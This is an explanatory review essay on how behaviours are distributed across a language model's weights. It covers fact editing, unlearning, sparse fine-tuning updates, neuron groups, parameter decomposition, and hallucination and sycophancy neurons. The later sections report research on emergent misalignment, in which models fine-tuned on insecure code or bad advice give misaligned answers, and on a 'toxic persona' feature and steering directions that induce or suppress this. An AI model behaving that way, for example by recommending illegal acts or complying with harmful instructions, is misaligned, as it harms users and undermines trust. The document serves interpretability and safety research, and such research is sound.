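Geneticists call a variant pleiotropic when it affects several traits, as many variants do that raise the risk of both schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Superposition gives weights a similar property. In a minimal example, a network has three features to represent and only two activations to do it with. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

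**w**₁ = (1, 0), **w**₂ = (−½, √3/2), **w**₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

To read a feature back, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. When only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the totals are 1, −½ and −½, so the network correctly reads 1, 0 and 0. When features 1 and 2 are both present, it reads each as ½ instead of 1. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

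These six stored numbers determine nine connections, because each feature's direction affects the reading of every feature. Changing the first number in **w**₂ from −½ to 0 lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1 to ¾, removes that feature's link with feature 1, and strengthens its negative link with feature 3 from −½ to −¾.

The links of −½ do nothing useful and exist because the features share space. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections interference weights. Olah and colleagues trained small networks to hold 100 features in 20 activations, starting from different random numbers. In the two networks they compared, the useful connections were always positive, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version with 128 features and 16 activations, useful and useless connections overlapped in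 size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary. They suspect that interference matters less for alignment than the useful connections do, but are not fully convinced.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looks for the same thing in a one-layer network with 2.9 million weights, trained on real text. To see which units affect which, the researchers expanded the model into about 331 million "virtual weights", each a direct connection between two interpretable units, such as a fragment of a word in the input and a possible next fragment. The strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment. In the training text "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

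The researchers scored virtual weights on how much each one alters the output and on whether removing it raises the loss. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the model's loss, which was about 3.3, by only 0.01. Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, but an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights provided 90% of the benefit. That is still some 8 million connections, more than the number of weights in the original model.

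This is more concentrated than it would be if countless connections contributed equally, but still far too diffuse for anyone to read the model connection by connection. The figures also describe text prediction in general. The study did not test any individual disposition, which might depend on a much smaller share of the connections.

The sharing has a direct consequence for editing, because nobody can delete a virtual weight on its own. The direct connection from input fragment *s* to output fragment *v* is a sum over the 256 numbers in the model's residual stream:

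connection(*s*, *v*) = *e*ₛ₁*o*₁ᵥ + *e*ₛ₂*o*₂ᵥ + … + *e*ₛ,₂₅₆*o*₂₅₆,ᵥ,

where the *e*'s are weights that encode the input and the *o*'s are weights that produce the output. Setting one *o* to zero removes just one of the 256 terms in this connection. The same *o* also appears in the connections to *v* from every other input and every internal feature, which the model's dimensions put at nearly 30,000. The connection is thus polygenic and the weight pleiotropic, so cutting single weights does little to the target and a little to a great many other things.

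### Locating facts and editing them

If knowledge depends on many weights in many places, finding its "location" should be of limited help in changing it. Researchers have tested this mainly on facts, which have a clear answer before the edit and a clear target after it. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether the results extend to other kinds of learning.

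The best-known editing method is ROME, introduced by Meng and colleagues in 2022. It relies on causal tracing, which scrambles a subject's name and then restores a few layers' activations at a time. On average, tracing pointed to the MLPs in the early and middle layers, so ROME rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix there. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) still lists locating a fact and then editing at that location among the mainstream approaches. A ROME edit is only loosely local, because in GPT-J the matrix holds about 67 million numbers and the edit can change all of them.

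Using ROME, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that tracing barely predicted where an edit would work. ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at every layer they tried except the last, including layers far from where tracing placed many of the facts. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Once they accounted for which layer had been edited, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance in success. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute because each layer adds to the same residual stream.

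Causal tracing may be part of the problem. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. The type of model matters too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. In one, tracing matched the best layers for editing almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, the correlation was only 0.33, even though three methods of locating facts agreed with one another.

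Truthfulness is more like a disposition than a single fact is. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, started from an earlier finding that 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the model Alpaca-7B seemed to encode truthfulness. Adding a fixed pattern to the activations of those heads made answers more truthful, and doing the same to random heads usually did not. Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed pattern with the best edit that training could find for the chosen heads. With these trained edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the original 16, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They also tested 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each sufficient, none of which had looked special beforehand.

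The candidate genes for depression likewise turned out to be no more associated with it than other genes. However, a gene's association reflects the effects of its naturally occurring variants, while an optimised edit shows what a head can be made to do. Wang and Veitch therefore found many places where an edit can control truthfulness, which is a weaker result than finding that truthfulness normally depends on all of them.

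A failed search might also mean only that the search method is poor. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two language models facts about fictitious authors while allowing only a random 10% of the MLP neurons' output weights (the **v**ᵢ) to change, so that the facts' location was known. They then tried to remove the facts by altering either those weights or a different random 10%. Across four methods of unlearning (training a model to lose specific knowledge), altering the weights where the facts had been planted gave no significant advantage in forgetting the target facts while keeping the rest.

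Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, ran a similar experiment and found more support for localisation. They planted the personal details of invented people in randomly chosen individual weights, then compared existing unlearning methods with one that was given the locations of those weights. The best existing method did almost as well as the informed one when judged by the model's answers about email addresses, but its changes were hardly any larger or better directed in the right weights than elsewhere. On this second measure, where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.515 and the informed method scored 0.915.

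They then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked again for the addresses the models were supposed to have lost. Models trained with the informed method leaked the fewest addresses, but the best existing method did equally well on phone numbers and driver's licences. The informed method also used a different training objective, so its advantage may not come entirely from knowing the location.

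Lee and colleagues did not try to bring the facts back by retraining, so the two experiments are compatible if an edit in the wrong place can stop a model from expressing a fact without removing it. Neither experiment shows how widely ordinary training spreads a fact, because the researchers chose the location in both. But they do show that location matters little for learning, since a random 5% or 10% of the eligible weights was enough to hold the new facts.

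Some kinds of localisation do help with facts that a model learned in the ordinary way. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited what three models knew about which sport various athletes play. They chose where to edit either by causal tracing or by finding the layers in which the model first retrieves the sport after reading the name. They then retrained each model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the retrieval layers recovered about 20% of the lost knowledge, while those edited at the locations chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63%. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports a comparable result for a model that handles images. Restricting unlearning to the MLPs that tracing ranked highest removed much of the target knowledge and kept most of the rest. When unlearning was restricted to randomly chosen layers,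 the model lost the target knowledge only as its other knowledge collapsed.

These results count against a perfectly even spread, but the regions they identify are large. One MLP layer of Llama-3-8B, a model that Guo and colleagues used, contains about 176 million weights, so a fact could be concentrated in a few layers and still depend on millions of weights. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, present stronger evidence for compact storage. They identified individual lists of weights that each encode a concept, and ablating these lists removed the associated knowledge. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the lists and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran.

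An edit can also change the answer to one question without changing much else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025) tested whether models treated an implanted fact like real knowledge. They checked whether models used the fact in related reasoning, whether they kept to it when challenged, and whether their activations resembled those for genuine facts. Edits to chosen parts of the network did not implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on many invented documents consistent with the fact often did, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. We would expect this difference if a belief involves many weights in many places, but the documents also show the fact in many contexts, which may explain the difference just as well.

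### How many weights fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changes most of the model's weights. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its answers, seems to change far fewer. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared published models before and after each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning left 6–15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning, in which they include direct preference optimization (DPO), left 68.5–96% unchanged.

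This result counts against the polygenic view less than it first seems to, because almost every matrix had a similar share of the changed weights, and the changes to a typical matrix did not reduce to a few simple patterns. The number of changed weights was also still very large. In one model with 8 billion weights, DPO changed 18.6%, or about 1.5 billion, compared with the thousands of genetic variants involved in schizophrenia.

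The percentages depend on rounding. Models usually run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, a weight has to move by about 1/256 of its own size before its rounded value changes. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004, or about 13 steps in the same direction at a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning. This is why about 99% of the weights look the same from one step to the next, although nearly all of them have a gradient. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small movements accumulate. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the share of changed weights grows as reinforcement learning goes on.

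In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a measure designed for this format. Reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged in the models they tested, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. The finished model runs on the rounded values, however, so a change too small to survive rounding cannot affect what the model does.

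The pattern of surviving changes is not random either. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting weights by reinforcement learning on different data. In one layer that they examined closely, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 58%, compared with about 43% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* adds that different reinforcement learning runs tend to push the weights in different directions, while supervised runs push them in more similar ones. Training may therefore favour certain weights in a given model without requiring any particular combination of changes to them.

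### Changed weights and necessary weights

A weight can change during training without contributing to the resulting behaviour, just as a genetic variant can be associated with a disorder without contributing to it. The gradient reflects everything in the training examples, including their style, length and vocabulary. A model fine-tuned on insecure code also learns about formatting code, and counting the changed weights doesn't distinguish changes related to formatting from those that lead it to write insecure code.

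Some experiments show directly that a full set of changes was unnecessary. Mukherjee and colleagues noted which weights had changed during two training runs, then went back to the starting model and trained only those. The new models did as well as the originals or slightly better, so being able to change the other weights had not helped. Some of the weights they did train may also have been unnecessary. Wang and Veitch restricted the change much more, matching the results of fine-tuning across the model by editing a single attention head.

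The number of changed weights can also understate how many weights a behaviour depends on. Fine-tuning may make a model use an ability it already had, in which case the behaviour also depends on weights that fine-tuning did not change. Editing only the changed weights would then miss part of the mechanism, although it might still stop the behaviour.

A better test is to restore chosen weights to their values before fine-tuning and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. If the behaviour fades in proportion to the number of weights restored, whichever ones the researcher picks, it is spread thinly in the sense that matters for editing. If restoring a small, well-chosen set removes nearly all of it, most of the other changes were incidental. The studies of sparse changes mainly measured how well models solved mathematics and reasoning problems, so they don't settle whether dispositions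 such as emergent misalignment are spread thinly.

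## The view that a few components carry the behaviour

A critic of the polygenic view can argue that behaviours often seem spread across many components only because researchers test components one at a time or divide the network in the wrong places. Several studies from 2026 support this argument, at least for narrow skills.

### Small groups of neurons

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly appeared together, without deciding in advance what the groups should do. Most searches instead start with a behaviour and look for the neurons that produce it.

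For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron by its apparent influence on the next word that the model considered most likely:

score = |*h* × ∂ log *p* / ∂*h*|.

Here *h* is the neuron's activation, *p* is the probability of that word, and the second factor is the rate at which log *p* changes as *h* changes. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then linked any two neurons that scored this high together far more often than expected from how often each did separately. They used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into tightly connected groups and kept the groups with at most 128 neurons.

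The scores are only estimates, so Shilov and colleagues tested the groups by ablation on new prompts. They measured the effect with the KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities *p*(*w*) for each possible next word with the probabilities *q*(*w*) after the ablation:

*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) log[*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)].

A divergence of 0 means that nothing changed. If a model was certain of a word and now gives it a probability of 50%, the divergence is about 0.7. If the probability falls below 1%, the divergence is about 5. A group of neurons counts as necessary on a prompt if silencing it produces a divergence of at least 0.7, and as sufficient if silencing the other neurons in its layers produces a divergence of no more than 0.2. The researchers also checked that silencing the group along with those other neurons made a difference, since otherwise any group would look sufficient. In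 all these tests, they left a handful of "always on" neurons running because these matter on a large share of all prompts.

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", silencing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while silencing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and silencing all of them except the group and four always-on neurons gave a median divergence of only 0.053. The six neurons therefore account for nearly all of their own layers' contribution to this prediction, though the model still relied on its attention heads and the neurons in its other 26 layers, which were left running.

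To see how each of the six neurons contributes, Shilov and colleagues used 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests. They again silenced the other neurons in the six layers, then tried all 64 combinations of keeping or silencing each of the six.

| Members of the group left running | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
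| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 does more on its own than any other, but silencing it alone changes almost nothing because other neurons can replace it. Someone who ablated the six neurons one at a time would find that each had an effect close to zero, and might well conclude that the behaviour was spread over thousands of neurons. Silencing all six together raises the divergence by 4.5, whereas their individual effects add up to less than 0.1.

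Other groups have less redundancy. In a group of seven neurons that copies a name from earlier in the text, silencing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is more like a rare mutation of large effect than a common risk variant.

Groups like these explain only a small part of what the model does. At least one group passed all the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% when the researchers shuffled the groups' members. Most of the groups complete stock phrases, suppress a word the model would otherwise overuse, or handle formatting and spelling. A language model sorted the groups by function and put 3.7% under retrieval and computation. The other 90% of prompts are not good evidence of diffuse storage, because the search covers only the last position in each prompt and can fail to group neurons that belong together.

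### Neurons shared by related tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether whole areas of ability, which are much broader than a skill like choosing a word to follow "an", also depend on small sets of neurons. They tested six models, each with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For example, the model should continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is".

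They scored each neuron on each pair:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer depends on the neuron. A neuron therefore needs two properties to score highly: it must respond to the difference between the prompts, and its response must affect the answer. For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons. They then gave the model a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with the values from that task's alternative prompt. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by these amounts:

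| Domain of the selected neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain (percentage points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

In genetic terms, the language neurons show pleiotropy within their domain and very little outside it. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Shared vocabulary within a domain does not seem to explain the pattern. Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, an old and much smaller model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Language was still separate from the three kinds of reasoning, but those were not separate from one another.

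The size of the losses depends heavily on the method. Replacing an activation with its value from the alternative prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered performance on language tasks by 19.6 points, whereas setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by 8.5. Zeroing them lowered performance in other domains by only 0.7 points, so the neurons are still selective for language tasks, but the model keeps most of its ability without them.

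The top 0.1% still amounts to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-32B, altering the top 0.05%, or roughly 900 neurons, lowered scores on related tasks by 15 points. Altering the top 5%, or about 88,000 neurons, lowered them by 43 points and lowered scores in other domains by nearly 17. The strongest neurons matter far more than the rest, but many weaker ones also contribute, so the pattern does not closely resemble either single-gene Huntington's disease or highly polygenic schizophrenia.

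### Splitting the weights into simpler pieces

Both studies use the neuron as their unit of analysis, although one neuron can serve several unrelated purposes. Parameter decomposition uses training to find better units in the weights.

A weight matrix *W* turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, needs only two lists, **v** and **u**. Given an input **x**, it computes one number, **v** · **x**, which measures how well the input matches **v**, and outputs that multiple of **u**. In effect, **v** sets what the piece responds to and **u** sets what it contributes. Any weight matrix is a sum of such pieces:

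*W* = **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + … + **u**ₙ**v**ₙᵀ.

There are endless ways to write this sum, and most of them don't help explain how the network works. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, looked for one in which the network needs only a few pieces on any given input. They allowed more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so that each feature in superposition could have its own piece. Their method repeats four steps.

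1. For an input **x**, small helper networks predict the importance of each piece, *g*ᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The computer multiplies each piece by *m*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ + (1 − *g*ᵢ)*r*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays whole, and one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount.
3. The network runs with the altered matrices, and the computer compares its output with the original output.
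4. Training adjusts the pieces and the helper networks to make the two outputs match, to keep the importances low, and to keep the sum of the pieces close to the original matrix.

The random amounts keep the method from missing pieces whose effects cancel. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed every supposedly unneeded piece together could treat the pair as irrelevant. Removing just one changes the output by 3. Shrinking the two by different random amounts also changes the output, so the trained method has to count both as important.

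This method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied a version of it to GPT-2-small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two of them sharply reduced the probability of the right sport for one athlete and left the other nearly unaffected. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had weakened the link in one direction only. Two sentences also provide little evidence about what else the pieces do.

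With thousands of pieces, random testing may never try the few combinations that would do the most damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, a procedure that searches for the reductions in unimportant pieces that change the output most. Training then has to find pieces for which even these reductions change the output little. They also added a penalty on pieces that are important on many inputs, which favours splitting up a piece that does two unrelated jobs.

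They tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert words to numbers and back. They split the 24 weight matrices outside those tables into as many as 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 of these had an appreciable effect, and on average the model needed 205 of them, or 2.1%, at each position in a text. Many of the pieces had recognisable functions. In the attention layers, a single piece typically spanned several heads, so a head-by-head search would have broken it up.

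The 205 pieces do not reproduce the model exactly. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 when Bushnaq and colleagues shrank the unimportant pieces at random, and to 2.94 when they removed them, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The results were much worse when the adversary searched for harmful reductions. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps, when the predictions no longer resembled the original ones.

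Training aimed for a model that would still work without any combination of its unimportant pieces, but it achieved this only for combinations that were not chosen to cause harm. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that perfect robustness is desirable, because an adversary can exploit faint interference from parts of the network that play no real role on a given input. The interference also leaves room for the polygenic picture, since thousands of pieces with negligible individual effects can have a very large effect when they all push in the same direction.

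### Editing one piece by hand

If a behaviour depends on few components, we should be able to change it by editing one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons such as ":)", which they call "emotion predictions" in their paper's introduction. They wanted to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". Always putting "o" after a colon would not work, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

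They found six pieces in one matrix of the network that respond to the opening character of an emoticon and to little else. They picked one and left its **v** alone, so that it would respond to the same inputs as before. They replaced its **u** with a strong push towards the letter "o":

*W*′ = *W* − (**u** + *α***o**)**v**ᵀ.

Here **o** is the unit vector that raises the probability of "o", and *α* sets the strength of the edit. The edit has a minus sign in front of *α* because **v** · **x** is negative when this piece responds to an emoticon.

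The edit worked, and a larger *α* made "o" more likely, but the edit also disturbed predictions elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues measured these side effects on the 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) on either side of each emoticon and across ordinary text. They compared the edit with LoRA, a compact form of fine-tuning, which they trained to produce the same change while altering as little else as possible. With 947 examples, LoRA matched the edit's success with fewer side effects both near the emoticons and across ordinary text. With only ten examples, it had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more across ordinary text.

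They call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. They also redirected a piece instead of deleting it, so the experiment shows that one piece can control what follows a colon in an emoticon, but not that the model's usual emoticons depend on that piece alone. Like a ROME edit, this edit can change all of the roughly 2.4 million weights in its matrix.

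### From narrow skills to broad dispositions

Grammar, arithmetic and emoticons have definite right answers. Shilov and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that training may reserve small groups of neurons for common computations that require precise answers, because this protects those computations from interference. Flattering users and making up facts are much less precisely defined tendencies, and they can appear in conversations about almost anything.

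The best evidence that such a tendency can be found in a few neurons comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They asked six models factual questions and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the activity of the MLP neurons, whether an answer was a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood. A penalty on the classifier's weights pushed most of them to zero, so it relied on fewer than one neuron in a thousand. In Mistral-7B, it correctly classified 78.4% of answers to trivia questions, compared with 61.7% for a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

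Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, trust misleading text, abandon correct answers under pressure and follow harmful instructions. This tendency to comply is much closer to a disposition than anything in the neuron communities. But the effect was modest. The compliance rate rose with an average slope of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If those are percentage points per unit of the factor, silencing the neurons would lower the rate by only two or three points.

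Later attempts to reduce hallucination itself by altering these neurons have mostly failed. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a few neurons can predict hallucinations. But when they silenced the nine they had found in Gemma 3 4B, the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. If those neurons caused hallucination, silencing them should have raised accuracy. Silencing random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%. This test differs from the earlier work, because Gao and colleagues altered only neurons whose activity was associated with hallucination, while Cavus and colleagues included every neuron the classifier used. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) silenced hallucination neurons in three models and found that the hallucination rate changed by 0.0019, which was not statistically significant.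 The paper interprets this as a sign that many neurons share the cause.

Cavus and colleagues also found a reason to distrust where their method located the behaviour. Of the 22 neurons they selected across three sets of questions, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with neurons outside the selection. A classifier that is penalised for each neuron it uses will keep one member of such a cluster, more or less arbitrarily, and drop the others. When they used a penalty that didn't favour short lists, at most a quarter of the selected neurons still ranked at the top. Geneticists face the same problem with neighbouring variants at a locus.

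Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, has responded better to small interventions. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) doubled the activations of ten neurons in Qwen3-4B. The model then corrected the mistake in 36 of 50 new prompts built on a false premise, up from 22. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned only the roughly 3% of MLP neurons that best predicted sycophancy. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of sycophantic choices fell from about 90% to 50% on both philosophy and language research questions. On political questions, it rose from 50% to 80%, and the model became slightly more accepting of delusional statements.

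These results show that a few neurons can influence a disposition, but not that it normally depends on them. Wang and Veitch's edits to attention heads have the same limitation. The results also varied across topics, so "sycophancy" may name several tendencies with partly different causes.

Personality traits look more widely spread than this evidence suggests. *DPN-LE* (2026) examined one middle layer in each of two models and counted the neurons whose activity differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations depending on the personality displayed. Averaged over five traits, these made up 29% of the neurons in the Llama model's layer and 40% in the Qwen model's. For openness alone, the counts were 5,799 and 9,491, respectively. These are correlations, so many of the neurons may have no influence on the trait. Thousands could differ simply because they receive the same signal from earlier in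 the network.

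## The view that many weights act through a few shared internal states

If the activity of thousands of neurons varies with a personality trait because they all receive the same signal, the trait is widespread among neurons but has a single immediate cause. Learned dispositions in general might work this way. Training would change many weights slightly, and most of those changes would affect behaviour through the same few activations. The liability threshold model has a similar structure, in which many genetic variants contribute to one total liability. Anyone who could reset a person's total would not need to know which variants had produced it. Nobody can do this to a patient, because liability is a statistical quantity and may not correspond to any one thing in the body. In a neural network, the total could be a number that the model computes, and researchers can change such numbers while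 the model runs.

### One change, counted in different units

Take a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It has 16,777,216 entries. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a rank-one matrix to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *s***uv**ᵀ,

where **u** and **v** have length one and *s* sets the strength of the change. Given an input **x**, the new term adds *s*(**v** · **x**)**u** to the output. If every entry of **u** and **v** is 1/64 in size, each of the 16.8 million weights moves by only *s*/4,096.

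For an input that points along **v**, all the weights contribute equally to the effect. Restoring one of them to its old value removes one part in 16.8 million. Restoring a whole row removes 0.024%, and restoring a random 1% of the weights, or about 168,000, removes about 1%. By this test the change is far more polygenic than schizophrenia. Yet a single operation cancels it. Projecting **u** out of the matrix's output gives

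(*I* − **uu**ᵀ)*W*′ = *W* − **uu**ᵀ*W*,

where *I* is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. The added term has gone. The price is that the original matrix also loses whatever it used to write along **u**, which is one of the 4,096 dimensions of its output.

The same change therefore has 16.8 million causes, 4,096 causes or one, depending on whether we count weights, rows or directions. The count of weights is also partly arbitrary, because a transformer's calculations don't depend on the particular coordinates used for the residual stream. We could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, make minor changes to the steps that rescale it, and get a network that gives identical answers. If *W* both reads from the stream and writes to it, and **u** and **v** are at right angles, some rotation aligns each vector with a single coordinate. The change then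 alters one weight instead of 16.8 million, but its rank is still one.

Rotating neurons would change the network's answers, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Genetic variants can't be rotated either, because a child either inherits a particular variant or doesn't. Geneticists therefore have a natural unit to count.

The rank of a weight change can overstate the number of internal states involved. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the change reinforcement learning makes to a typical weight matrix is not low-rank. But the changes across dozens of layers might all push the residual stream in the same direction, or most of the change within each matrix might be unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Only a test on the activations can show whether a disposition acts through a few internal states.

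### Small adapters and shared directions

The fine-tuning method LoRA builds the rank-one structure into training. It freezes *W* and learns a sum of *r* terms of the form **uv**ᵀ, so a rank-one adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 8,192 adjustable numbers. In 2025 Turner and colleagues used LoRA to look for the simplest setting in which emergent misalignment would appear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner's team got down to a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. Across all the team's experiments, models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of answers stayed coherent.

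LoRA rules out complicated changes, so this result does not establish that ordinary fine-tuning makes a simple one. But adapters may make simple changes even when they have room for complicated ones. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model learned to pick the risky option in invented scenarios that never labelled it as risky, and afterwards it described itself as risk-taking. The researchers recorded what the adapter added to the activations at 20 positions in a training example and 20 positions in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 additions lay along the same line. They also trained a single direction from scratch and added it to the activations without any adapter. This worked at least as well as the adapters on every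 task without a hidden trigger.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports something similar for mathematics. Adding trained directions to the activations improved most models about as much as reinforcement learning on all their weights, and LoRA usually closed any remaining gap. The paper's working assumption is that an added direction can only amplify features a network already has. If so, the small trained change makes the network use an existing ability, which may still depend on any number of older weights.

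Wang, Engels and colleagues also retrained the direction for one task from different random starting points, and the resulting directions had low cosine similarity with one another. Removing one of these directions from a model that relied on another might have very little effect.

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment by subtracting a misaligned model's average activations during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an ordinary model's activations made the model misaligned. Removing the same direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned, so separate fine-tuning runs had come to rely on a similar internal state.

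Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that state in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a list, in this case of 2.1 million. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. They then added each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most to the original model, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its rise in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

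One of their experiments looks much like a liability threshold. They varied the share of bad examples in the training data. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, but the model still gave no misaligned answers on their test. Those answers appeared once the share reached 25% for health advice, or 75% for code. However, the result could simply mean that activations are a more sensitive measure than a count of bad answers.

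The shared state seems to have more than one dimension, much as the liabilities to 14 psychiatric disorders vary along five genetic factors. Adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different training data also activated different mixtures of the ten features.

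Some features suppress misalignment, whereas persona features drive it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the features whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice, many of which normally accompany explanations and practical guidance. Strengthening the one that had fallen most brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making them incoherent. But weakening such features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly suggests that safe behaviour in many domains depends on shared directions that narrow training can weaken. Removing only the toxic persona would not restore this protection.

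The shared state also doesn't account for everything that varies between misaligned models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spreads quite evenly across subjects but less evenly across tasks. For instance, models trained to be bad tutors were much more misaligned on tutoring prompts in every subject than models trained to give bad critiques, so part of what they learned must be specific to the task.

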